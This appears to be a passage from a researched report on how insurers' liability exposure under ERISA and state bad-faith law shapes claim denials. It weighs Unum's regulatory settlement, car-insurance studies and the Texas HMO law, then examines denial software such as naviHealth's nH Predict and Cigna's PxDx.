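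This memo is the plainest statement on record of an insurer connecting its treatment of claims to what a court could make it pay. But it is only one memo, it concerns disability insurance, and whoever chose the twelve settlements may have favored expensive ones. "Course of action" could also refer to how hard the company would fight in court rather than whether it would pay. The memo became public in a suit by Grahm Schneider, a policyholder with herniated disks, who lost his bad-faith claim at trial. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning for a right to damages, sent it to every senator just before a debate on the subject.

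The reclassification strategy continued after the memo. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida cited the memo when rejecting an attempt by Unum, which had merged with Provident in 1999, to bring a doctor's individually purchased policies under ERISA. Unum had argued that the doctor's practice had an employee benefit plan because several of its doctors' premiums were on a single bill. *Florida Federal Court Rules Against Unum*, by the doctor's law firm, SDV, describes the case.

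### What Unum's regulators found

Between 2001 and 2004, juries awarded four Unum policyholders between $7.7 million and $60 million each for bad faith, according to SDV. Lawyers for policyholders accused the company of limiting approvals by requiring a matching number of denials, a practice Plaintiff Magazine (2017) calls the "net-terminations ratio." State regulators opened a joint examination in 2003, and all fifty states took part. At the same time, the U.S. Department of Labor was investigating the company under ERISA.

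The settlement, described in the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Report of the Targeted Multistate Market Conduct Examination* (2004), included a $15 million fine. It also required the company to add regulator-approved directors, give significant weight to Social Security's findings that a claimant was disabled, and offer a new review to people whose claims it had denied or cut off. The company mailed 290,903 notices. Only 23,190 people, about 8%, completed the forms, and the company reversed its decisions at least in part on 9,672 of their claims, or 41.7%. It paid or set aside $676.2 million on those claims.

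The results differ sharply between group policies, which are mostly bought by employers and governed by ERISA, and individual policies, which are mostly subject to state law. The figures come from the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Report of the Multistate Market Conduct Examination* (2008), except for the averages in the last row, which are calculated from them.

| | Group policies | Individual policies |
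|---|---|---|
| Notified claimants who asked for a new review | 29% | 21.7% |
| Of those, claimants who completed the forms | 31.5% | 20.7% |
| Reviewed claims that the company reversed, fully or partly | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Additional benefits | $558.6 million | $117.6 million |
| Average per reversed claim | About $63,000 | About $155,000 |

The companies in the group handled both kinds of claims from the same locations under the same procedures, so this is about as close as the record comes to one insurer working under two sets of remedies. The reversal rate was twice as high where claimants could not win damages, even though the individual claims were worth more, which fits the incentive model well.

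Other explanations are possible. The new review excluded anyone whose claim had ended in a court judgment or a settlement. Lawyers were willing to take strong individual claims, so many of those claimants may already have sued and left the pool, which would make the remaining individual claims weaker on average. The state remedy would still have had an effect, but by correcting denials after the fact rather than preventing them. Group and individual policies can also define disability differently, and the company's own staff made the new decisions.

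Exposure to punitive damages under state law also did not fully deter improper denials. Unum faced such damages on its individual policies throughout, yet it still had to reverse more than a fifth of the denials it reviewed on those policies.

In *Trust Law as Regulatory Law*, a law review article on the Unum scandal, Langbein (2007) blamed "a major failing" in how federal courts understood their role in ERISA cases. He objected that judges deferred to a decision-maker with money at stake, which could use that deference, in a phrase DeBofsky quotes, to "line its own pockets by denying meritorious claims." In a 1997 case against Unum, a California federal judge had similarly written that there was "no practical or legal deterrent to unscrupulous claims practices."

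Regulators changed Unum's behavior without any change in ERISA's remedies. When examiners sampled denials the company had issued between January 2005 and the end of 2007, they found errors in three of 100 group claims and none of 50 individual ones, well under the 7% error rate they would have tolerated. The samples were small and the company knew regulators were watching, but the improvement was large. It came from officials who could open claim files, approve directors and make a company reconsider old decisions. State regulators have those powers over insurers but not over self-insured plans. Lawsuits by individual policyholders may also have helped prompt the process, since an earlier Tennessee examination of Provident had concentrated on claims in litigation.

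### People outside ERISA who could sue

Public employees offer another comparison because ERISA does not cover their health plans. Hunt, Saari and Traw (1998), of the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, studied three public employers for the Kaiser Family Foundation (now KFF) while Congress was considering whether to let workers in ERISA plans sue under state law. For *Impact of Potential Changes to ERISA*, they interviewed the people who had handled appeals and lawsuits at the California public employees' system (CalPERS), which covered about a million people, the Los Angeles school district (70,000) and the state of Colorado (30,000).

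Very few members had sued. CalPERS counted fifteen to twenty lawsuits in seven years, the school district's staff could recall three in fourteen years, and Colorado had three in seven. That is 0.3 to 1.4 lawsuits a year per 100,000 members. Most of the CalPERS cases concerned bone marrow transplants for breast cancer, which the plans excluded as experimental, and two concerned round-the-clock skilled nursing care. Most settled before trial, often with the plan paying for at least part of the treatment. Assuming an average of $100,000 a lawsuit, Hunt and colleagues estimated the direct cost of appeals and litigation at 3 to 13 cents per member per month.

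The paper listed reasons why private employees might sue more. All three programs had strong internal appeals, the availability of punitive damages was limited, and the employers did not decide medical necessity. Public employees may also be less inclined to sue.

Lawsuit data from a large California insurer offer some evidence of ERISA's effect. The insurer faced 3.2 lawsuits a year per 100,000 members from 1985 to 1988 and 2.4 after the Supreme Court's *Pilot Life* decision, a fall of 25%. The comparison is imprecise because the Court decided the case in April 1987, so the earlier period includes more than a year in which the decision already applied. The counts also combine members with group and individual coverage. The insurer began keeping separate records in 1993, and over the next three and a half years it faced 9.3 lawsuits per 100,000 members with individual policies and 1.3 per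 100,000 with group coverage.

People who could win damages under state law sued about seven times as often as those who could not. Hunt and colleagues did not attribute the whole gap to the law. People who buy their own insurance may be sicker, and many individual policies excluded particular conditions, which gave policyholders more to dispute.

These lawsuit counts cannot show whether the insurer refused fewer claims by individual members, because lawsuits would be rare if the threat of damages had made insurers careful and also if hardly anyone could use the threat. The counts do allow a rough check on the incentive model. Stris cites an estimate that 1.9 million people in ERISA plans had health claims denied each year, when those plans covered about 137 million people, or roughly 1,400 denials per 100,000. If people with individual policies received denials at the same rate, 9.3 lawsuits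 per 100,000 would mean that about 0.7% of denials led to a suit. The 1% in the example was therefore not far off, but $1 million was probably too high for an average case. The table below uses 0.7% for q and keeps p at 8%. For the average cost of a lawsuit, it uses first Hunt and colleagues' assumption of $100,000 and then the $650,000 average from the Provident memo.

| Wrongly refused benefit | Insurer's expected gain under ERISA | With damages, $100,000 a case | With damages, $650,000 a case |
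|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $920 | $220 | −$3,630 |
| $10,000 | $9,200 | $8,500 | $4,650 |
| $100,000 | $92,000 | $91,300 | $87,450 |

These crude numbers, from different years and kinds of insurance, suggest that damages at realistic levels do not make it unprofitable to refuse expensive care. Damages matter most for inexpensive care that prevents serious harm, such as a drug or a few days of monitoring, which automated review also lets insurers refuse cheaply. But the averages hide rare, enormous verdicts, and executives who fear one may be more cautious than an expected-value calculation would imply.

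### What bad-faith laws did to car insurance claims

Until the 1970s, most insurance customers had a remedy much like ERISA's. Under a nineteenth-century English rule, a policyholder could recover no more than the policy amount, even if the insurer had broken the contract on purpose. States moved away from the rule because, as Bogan puts it, insurers with no further liability often treated customers unfairly. The turning point was *Gruenberg v. Aetna* (1973), in which the California Supreme Court let a businessman sue for more than his policy was worth. After a fire, a claims representative had suggested to the investigator that the businessman had too much insurance, and prosecutors charged him with arson. He declined to answer the insurer's questions until a judge had dismissed the charges, and the insurer then refused to pay for that reason. By 1997, courts in 27 other states had followed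 California. Congress passed ERISA in 1974, just as this change was beginning.

States adopted the new remedy at different times, and some never did, so economists can compare what insurers paid with and without it. They have mostly used uninsured motorist claims, which drivers file with their own insurers after crashes caused by uninsured drivers. Disputes over these claims, like those over health claims, are between customers and the companies that sold them their policies, and they often concern medical treatment.

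*The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions* (Browne, Pryor and Puelz, 2004) uses 1992 data on claims closed by more than 60 insurers in 38 jurisdictions, 15 of which had no bad-faith remedy. It controls for injury severity, other limits on lawsuits and whether the claimant had a lawyer. Insurers paid more where the remedy existed, both for economic losses and for pain and suffering. The difference was larger for claimants without lawyers, which surprised Browne and colleagues. If that is right, the remedy changed how insurers treated people who were unlikely to sue, as a deterrent should. But a single year of data cannot rule out that states with bad-faith laws differ in other ways that raise payments.

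*Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) followed 42 states from 1972 to 1997 and used the different dates on which they adopted bad-faith liability to estimate its effect. Payments rose when a state adopted it, even after allowing for possible increases in the losses policyholders claimed. Insurers also became less likely to underpay, and the effect showed little sign of wearing off. This is the best evidence that the threat of damages makes insurers pay more.

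Asmat and Tennyson (2016), in *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, used surveys of claims from 1977, 1987 and 1997 to test whether the tort remedy for bad faith increased litigation. Once a policyholder had sued, the likelihood of a trial rose by more than 20% in the first years after the earliest states adopted the remedy. It then fell steadily, and by 1997 it was more than 10% below the likelihood in states without the remedy. Lawsuits also rose at first, by nearly 5%, and later declined. Asmat and Tennyson think that the two sides disagreed about who would win because it was unclear at first what counted as bad faith, and that settlements became easier as court decisions clarified the rules.

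Higher payments are good only if insurers had been paying too little. Tennyson has also made the opposing case, with William Warfel, in *First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability*, a 2008 paper for a trade association of insurers. The paper examined nearly 6,000 uninsured motorist claims from 1997. In states that allowed the full range of damages, insurers asked for an independent medical examination on 4.1% of claims, against 14.8% elsewhere. Paid claims in those states were also more likely to have features that adjusters associate with fraud. Fewer had a police report from the scene (79.2% against 84.8%), and more involved no visible injury (70% against 62.4%) or had a sprain as the worst injury (69.1% against 60.7%).

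Tennyson and Warfel concluded that insurers were afraid to challenge doubtful claims. They cited the legal scholar Alan Sykes, who found cases in which courts punished insurers for reasonably disputing claims. In one Arkansas case, a jury awarded $5 million in punitive damages after a claims representative remarked that the tax authorities might ask about the policyholder's inventory, but the state's supreme court overturned the award.

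A sprain without a police report is often genuine, though. Tennyson and Warfel also compared the medical examinations and warning signs without adjusting for other differences between the states. Insurers facing damages may have ordered fewer examinations partly because they had been using some of them to wear claimants down. These insurers had their own staff audit medical bills on 33.2% of claims, compared with 22.9% for insurers not facing damages. The threat of damages seems to have discouraged expensive, confrontational review, while routine paper review increased. It might not discourage a health insurer from using software to check claims, as long as the insurer was careful about how it used the results.

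All of these studies share a limit that matters for health insurance. The 1997 database contains only claims on which the insurer paid something, so researchers can use it to detect underpayment but not outright refusal. Coverage of a nursing stay is usually all or nothing. Car crash victims have also usually been treated before the dispute over payment begins, unlike patients refused in advance.

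### Texas after 1997

The Texas liability law was a more direct test, since it applied to health insurers. Governor George W. Bush worried that it would bring a surge of lawsuits, and he let it become law without his signature. After two years, patients had filed five lawsuits, according to California Healthline's *Right-to-Sue*, which summarized a Washington Post article. Medical spending per member at the state's full-service HMOs rose 0.7% in the period after September 1997, compared with 4.5% in the previous six months, according to New York Times figures cited in California Healthline's *Texas*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Texas, Others Tackle Managed Care Complaints Via Appeals, Not Lawsuits* (2001) reports that officials in California, Maryland and Texas told reporters a right to sue would not overwhelm the courts.

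Consumer Watchdog took the Texas numbers as proof that liability deters bad decisions without causing litigation. Heritage Foundation's *Why the Texas HMO Liability Law Is Not a Proven Model* disputed how supporters of a federal law were using them. Heritage had the stronger argument, because the liability law also set up independent review of medical necessity disputes, which could have settled many of the cases that would otherwise have gone to court. Texas also passed other rules for HMOs in the same year. A lawyer for the Texas Association of Health Plans complained in Managed Care's *State Initiatives* that the industry had wanted independent review as an alternative to liability and got both.

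The spending figures are just as hard to interpret. Texas HMOs lost more than $322 million in 1997, after losing $147 million the year before, so they had reasons to hold down spending regardless of whether patients could sue. Slower spending growth also does not show whether patients got the care they needed. If liability had made insurers more generous, one would expect spending to rise faster.

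Early independent reviews went against insurers about half the time, but nobody measured whether insurers refused less care after the Texas liability law took effect in September 1997. Lawyers may have held back from suing partly because they doubted that the law would survive an ERISA challenge. In 2004, *Davila* ended such suits by members of employer plans.

### The patients' rights bills and their price

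Texas mattered in Washington because Congress was considering a similar right for everyone in an employer plan. A case from a 1998 Senate hearing, which Roosevelt Forward retells, shows what supporters wanted to change. Frank Wurzbacher was controlling his prostate cancer with expensive injections when his employer switched insurers. The new insurer would not cover the full cost of the injections but offered to cover surgical castration in full. He could not afford the injections, so he had the operation. Soon afterwards the insurer reversed its decision. Under ERISA he could have sued only for the injections, which he no longer needed.

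Opponents argued mainly about cost, and estimates of the increase in premiums differed by a factor of forty or more. The consultancy Muse Associates, in a January 1998 study cited by Consumer Watchdog, predicted that premiums would rise by 0 to 0.2% under a bill that would have ended preemption of claims for injury and wrongful death. The Congressional Budget Office estimated 1.2% for legislation similar to the Texas law. The Barents Group, another consultancy, estimated up to 8.6% and said that 1.8 million people could lose their insurance. Hunt and colleagues' figures imply a premium of about $108 per person per month, so the monthly increases would be at most 22 cents, about $1.30 and up to about $9.30 per person.

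Much of the disagreement was probably about how insurers would behave rather than about lawsuits. Hunt and colleagues calculated that the California insurer's litigation had cost about 0.25% of premiums before ERISA protected it, and that twice as much litigation would cost 0.5%. An increase of 8.6% makes sense only if insurers approve far more care, or if employers and insurers spend heavily to protect themselves. Hunt and colleagues thought insurers might loosen their standards to avoid lawsuits, which would raise costs, or write clearer standards and explain them better, which could leave costs unchanged or lower them.

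The premium estimates pose a problem for both sides. If liability would barely change premiums, it would probably not change many coverage decisions. If it would raise premiums a lot, insurers must currently be refusing a great deal of care that they would approve under threat of damages. Patients would be entitled to some of that care and some would be wasteful, but the estimates do not show how much of each.

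Employers also objected that the bills would expose them, as well as insurers, to damages. In *The Dingell-Norwood Bill*, a memo for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, Kenty and Sabatino (1999) warned of jury trials and punitive damages against companies that sponsored health plans. The House passed that bill's provisions in October 1999, but negotiations with the Senate, which had passed its own version, failed. The two chambers failed to agree again in 2001, when Bush, by then president, repeated the warning about lawsuits that he had given in Texas.

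Roosevelt Forward blames fears of frivolous lawsuits and higher premiums, and President Clinton's impeachment. The impeachment was over by February 1999, so it cannot explain either of the later failures. The fear of costs probably explains more. When Congress next rewrote health insurance law, in 2010, it gave patients external review but left ERISA's remedies unchanged.

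## What company documents and investigations show about denial algorithms

Insurers seldom describe the software they use in denying care. Most of what the public knows about denial algorithms comes from documents that employees leaked to reporters or companies gave to Senate investigators and courts. These documents describe two programs in some detail. One, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The other, Cigna's PxDx, finds claims for tests and procedures that do not match the patient's diagnosis.

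### How nH Predict works

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care (care after a hospital stay, mostly in nursing and rehabilitation facilities) for Medicare Advantage insurers. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, paid $6 million for the small firm that had built the algorithm and renamed it naviHealth. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020 through its Optum division, in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, traced this history in a series on the algorithm. They found that naviHealth also worked for Humana and several Blue Cross plans.

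A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation into a program. The coordinator then answers questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help she needs to reach the toilet. The program looks for similar people in a database of about six million past patients. It produces a six-page report that estimates how much the patient's mobility will improve, how much therapy and help she will need, and how many days she will stay, and gives a target discharge date. Coordinators run the program while the patient is in the hospital and again after she reaches the nursing facility.

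Suppose the woman with the broken hip is 70 and in a Medicare Advantage plan. Her doctors want three weeks of therapy, and the program estimates 14.2 days. Her coordinator might schedule a review for day 12 and collect the facility's notes. If the coordinator thinks she still needs daily skilled care, the plan keeps paying. Otherwise the coordinator sends the case to a physician, who can end coverage with two days' notice. The estimate helps determine when the coordinator reviews her case, but it does not settle the outcome.

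The company and patients' lawyers disagree about who sees the estimate. UnitedHealth describes the program as a planning aid for facilities, patients and families. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told Ross and Herman that her clients never receive the report and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself.

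An estimate based on similar patients is an average, and some patients will need more time. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni pointed out to Ross and Herman that a patient's condition can change in ways nobody could predict at admission. Past stays are also a poor measure of medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, noted that people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have bad insurance. NaviHealth says its database includes Medicare Advantage members. If their insurers cut some of those stays short, the program's estimates may partly reflect earlier refusals of coverage rather than how fast people recover.

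### UnitedHealth's account and the 1% target

UnitedHealth gave its fullest public account of nH Predict in February 2026, in a lawsuit by Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a naviHealth staff of about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. Coordinators may approve care but may not deny it. When a coordinator cannot tell whether a service is medically necessary, a medical director reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. According to the company, only medical directors deny care, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. It also says that naviHealth does not use the program for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the sickest patients.

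The filing confirms that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews, although they make the final decision on the dates. It also states that coordinators have not used the program in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they did so earlier. Senators held a hearing on Medicare Advantage denials that same month.

Ross and Herman describe a company that gave the estimate much more weight. Confidential documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company measured this across a coordinator's whole caseload, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total.

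A target like this allows one patient to stay longer than predicted if others leave earlier. If ten patients each have a prediction of ten days and one needs twenty, the total is 110 days. To bring it down to 101, the coordinator would need the other nine to leave a day early on average. The 2023 target also counted short stays, which happen when patients soon return to the hospital or choose to recover at home. Those stays help offset longer ones, even though returning to the hospital is a bad outcome for the patient.

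A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% figure drew on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth said it does not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, said that her managers held her to the 1% figure and that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

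The two accounts agree about who signs a denial. Even if a physician signs every one, the target can still affect decisions. According to UnitedHealth, a coordinator can extend a patient's stay without involving a physician, and the target discourages extensions. A coordinator who is close to the limit has a reason to refer a doubtful case to a physician instead of approving it, and the physician then reviews a file that a colleague has already declined to approve.

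The dispute is over whether the physicians relied on the estimate. In 2021, coordinators complained in internal messages that physicians had overruled them and cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor answered that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

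One patient's records contradict UnitedHealth more directly. In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was estimated to need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in a written finding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She could not dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative." However, UnitedHealth did not own naviHealth at the time, and Walter's insurer was a Wisconsin company, Security Health Plan.

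Dolores Millam's case came after the acquisition. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date. A judge eventually ordered it to pay in full for the stay, which had cost almost $40,000. The timing is consistent with the claim that the company managed patients' stays to match the algorithm's predictions, but it does not show what the physician considered.

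STAT's evidence is strongest on the target itself, which the company explained but did not deny. It is weaker on how strictly supervisors enforced the target across a workforce of thousands, because the accounts come from at most eight former employees, nearly all anonymous. Some of them thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Shorter stays can also be good for patients, because nursing homes had long kept some people for as many days as Medicare would pay for, and most patients would rather be at home. Optum executives reported in a 2022 paper that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care, but the savings could come from ending unnecessary days, necessary ones or both.

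### Admission denials at three insurers

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, for internal records on prior authorization. Together the three companies covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages, and its report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), gives the share of admission requests that each company initially denied.

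| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Requests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 272,687 |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 46,395 |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 8,393 |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 65,897 |
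| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% | 32,752 |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% | 8,882 |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% | 189,762 |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 39,468 |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% | 6,618 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, across all three kinds of facility, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate, the only one it had to report to Medicare, rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. Post-acute requests are a small share of the total, so regulators could not have seen the rise in post-acute denials in the figures they collected.

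CVS's denial rate was fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by about 40%. More patients therefore received denials.

### Did the algorithm raise the denial rates?

UnitedHealthcare's rising denials are a poor test of nH Predict, though they are often cited as evidence against it. The table covers refusals to admit patients, whereas the program's best-documented use is deciding when to review patients already in a facility. The subcommittee published no comparable figures on how often insurers ended stays early, which is the decision the 1% target would have affected.

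UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, two of the three kinds of facility in the table. If that was also true in 2022, the program cannot explain the increases there. Based on the subcommittee's figures, UnitedHealthcare issued about 52,000 more post-acute denials in 2022 than in 2019. These hospitals account for about 40% of the increase and skilled nursing facilities for about 60%.

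The other insurers' denial rates also make a simple link to the algorithm unlikely. Humana has used naviHealth since 2017, yet it denied a slightly smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied about 19% of these requests every year, and UnitedHealthcare's rate was still well below that after rising ninefold.

Timing does not settle the question either. The Senate staff treated 2022, the year with the highest denial rates, as the first full year in which naviHealth managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth's court filing says naviHealth began working for the insurer in July 2019. Whichever date is used, UnitedHealthcare made other changes at the same time. It processed more than four times as many prior authorization requests for home health care in 2022 as in 2021, which could mean that it was sending people home instead of to facilities. UnitedHealthcare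 told the staff that the increase came from new authorization requirements for some home care, a change in Medicare's billing periods, and patients' growing preference for care at home.

The rest of the record suggests that the algorithm was one part of a company-wide effort to spend less on post-acute care. Medicare's admission criteria changed little in these years apart from temporary pandemic waivers, so changes to those criteria do not explain the rise in denials. The last article in STAT's series reported that UnitedHealth used secret internal rules to keep some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, out of rehabilitation altogether. Such rules would increase denials at rehabilitation hospitals even without an algorithm's predictions.

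Humana offers a clearer example of rising denials without any known use of software. Its staff regularly discussed sample cases so that reviewers would decide similar cases alike. Two sessions on long-term acute care hospitals in 2020 had seven reviewers each, while two in late 2021 had more than 120 each. In the 2021 sessions, presenters stressed the high cost of these hospitals, and the correct answer in both sample cases was to deny. The denial rate for these hospitals then rose from 49.5% to 61.4%. Part of the increase was a return to normal after the pandemic, since the 2022 rate was only about 7% above the 2019 rate. The Senate staff found no evidence of how far Humana used predictive software in denials, and they considered the figures troubling whether people or programs had made the decisions.

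### Software that can only approve

All three insurers told the Senate staff that their automated systems could only approve requests and that anything else went to a person. The companies' internal tests show how such systems can still affect denials.

In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a model that sorted requested procedures into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. The model could not deny requests itself. It weighed how often reviewers denied the service, the risk of fraud or waste, and what the company would save by skipping a human review. Minutes of an April meeting record that testing had led to faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning more denials. The company said this was because reviewers using the model found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, and the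 extra denials may have been correct, but the committee knew about the increase when it tentatively approved the model the next month.

CVS tested a model that predicted which hospital and post-acute admissions its staff would approve, running it on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests at two settings. At the stricter setting, 1.5% of requests were "mistakes," automatic approvals of cases that staff would have denied, and CVS had a net gain of about $3.6 million. At the looser setting, the rate was 2.1%, and CVS lost more than $400,000.

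Post-acute requests had a mistake rate of 5.2% at the stricter setting, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admissions but only 2% of post-acute ones. CVS first used the model in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities.

This is a sensible way to tune a model if the denials it imitates are correct. If some are wrong, the model learns to send similar cases back to the people who made the errors. In its test, CVS counted care it would rather not have paid for as a mistake, but did not count care its staff should have approved.

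CVS's estimates from October 2022 explain the emphasis. Automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient stays would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. The company's 225,000 denials of such stays had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. These figures cover all of CVS's insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage. Earlier that year, CVS had set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

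CVS also bought a service called Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities. Staff first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but soon projected savings of $77.3 million from a wider rollout. CVS ended the service in 2023.

Reviewers at CVS could see notes showing what the company's predictive tools had recommended. CVS told Senate staff that it did not direct reviewers to read those notes or base decisions on them. UnitedHealthcare told its own committee that the clinician must verify the evidence its software highlighted. These statements do not establish how much a recommendation influences a reviewer who is short of time.

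In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees also discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal. One wrote that the goal was to make "the correct decision early in the process" and avoid having it overturned. Better information at the start would help patients too, but a model that flags likely appeals would direct more careful review to the patients expected to appeal, and wrongly denied patients who never appeal would gain nothing. The emails do not show whether the company built such a model.

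### PxDx: denial by matching codes

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) software compares codes and makes no predictions. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. When a doctor's bill arrives, the software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Cigna can pay matching claims automatically. Claims that don't match go into batches that a company physician can reject with an electronic signature.

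In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published internal Cigna records it had obtained. The records show that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in that period.

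Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, was open about its purpose. Before PxDx, reviewing a small claim often cost Cigna more than paying it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the system a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They also noted that it would "create a negative customer experience," but Cigna added the test. Muney said that the system blocked unneeded or even harmful care and that everyone gains when costs fall.

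Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, the company would keep 95% of the denied amount. This fits the incentive model described earlier for low-cost claims, where software makes review worthwhile for the insurer and few patients have enough at stake to object.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose employer's plan Cigna managed, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an external reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid.

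Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. When reporters asked whether PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said that was incorrect but declined to give details. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed the claim about faster payment because Cigna had already been paying these claims without review.

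Cigna is right that a PxDx denial differs from a refusal to admit someone to a nursing facility, because the patient has already had the test and risks only money. But a patient who has received one such bill may skip the next test. Cigna's reply also did not rebut the main finding, that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have read the patient's record, although mismatched codes may often be a good reason to refuse payment.

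UnitedHealth's physicians probably had more time per case than Cigna's. UnitedHealthcare denied about 74,500 post-acute admissions in 2022, based on a calculation from the Senate figures. That would be two or three denials per working day for each of the 122 medical directors that naviHealth reported in 2026. The directors also review approvals, requests to extend stays and cases from other insurers, so their workload was heavier than that, but it would still have been far lighter than Cigna's. The phrase "a physician made the decision" can describe the process at either company.

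### What remains secret

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, which is hearing the Medicare Advantage members' suit, ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much more about nH Predict. The *Order* (2026) covers documents on how the program works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its AI Review Board's records on the program and documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made post-acute recommendations, back to November 2017. The documents on evaluation, pay and discipline could show how much the 1% target mattered.

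The court let UnitedHealth withhold the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines on grounds of relevance rather than trade secrecy. Federal law had preempted most of the members' claims, and those that remained concerned whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The accuracy of the program's predictions has little bearing on that promise. Preemption has therefore limited the evidence the members can obtain as well as the remedies they can win.

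The court also declined to order documents about practices at rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. It accepted UnitedHealth's statement that naviHealth does not use the program there, because the members had offered no contrary evidence. Yet in the same order, the court cited the doubling of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate as a reason to allow discovery, and those hospitals account for a large part of that increase.

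The accuracy of nH Predict is still unknown. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that its database draws on years of reports from care providers, but it would not disclose the exact sources or how patients break down by age, race, gender or income. It could not cite a peer-reviewed study comparing predicted discharge dates with patient outcomes. The 90% error rate alleged in the lawsuit is based on appeals, not on a test of the predictions. UnitedHealth has the records for a useful test, which would compare falls, returns to the hospital and deaths among patients whose coverage ended near the predicted date with those among similar patients whose coverage continued.

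Cigna has not said how many claims PxDx approves for each one it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system mostly speeds up payment, as Cigna says, or mostly refuses it. When Amanda Ford, who arranges rehabilitation for patients at a Massachusetts hospital, asked insurers to explain individual denials, they told her the information was proprietary. Medicare officials considered requiring insurers to report which software they used in each prior authorization decision, but concluded that the information was not worth the extra work for insurers.

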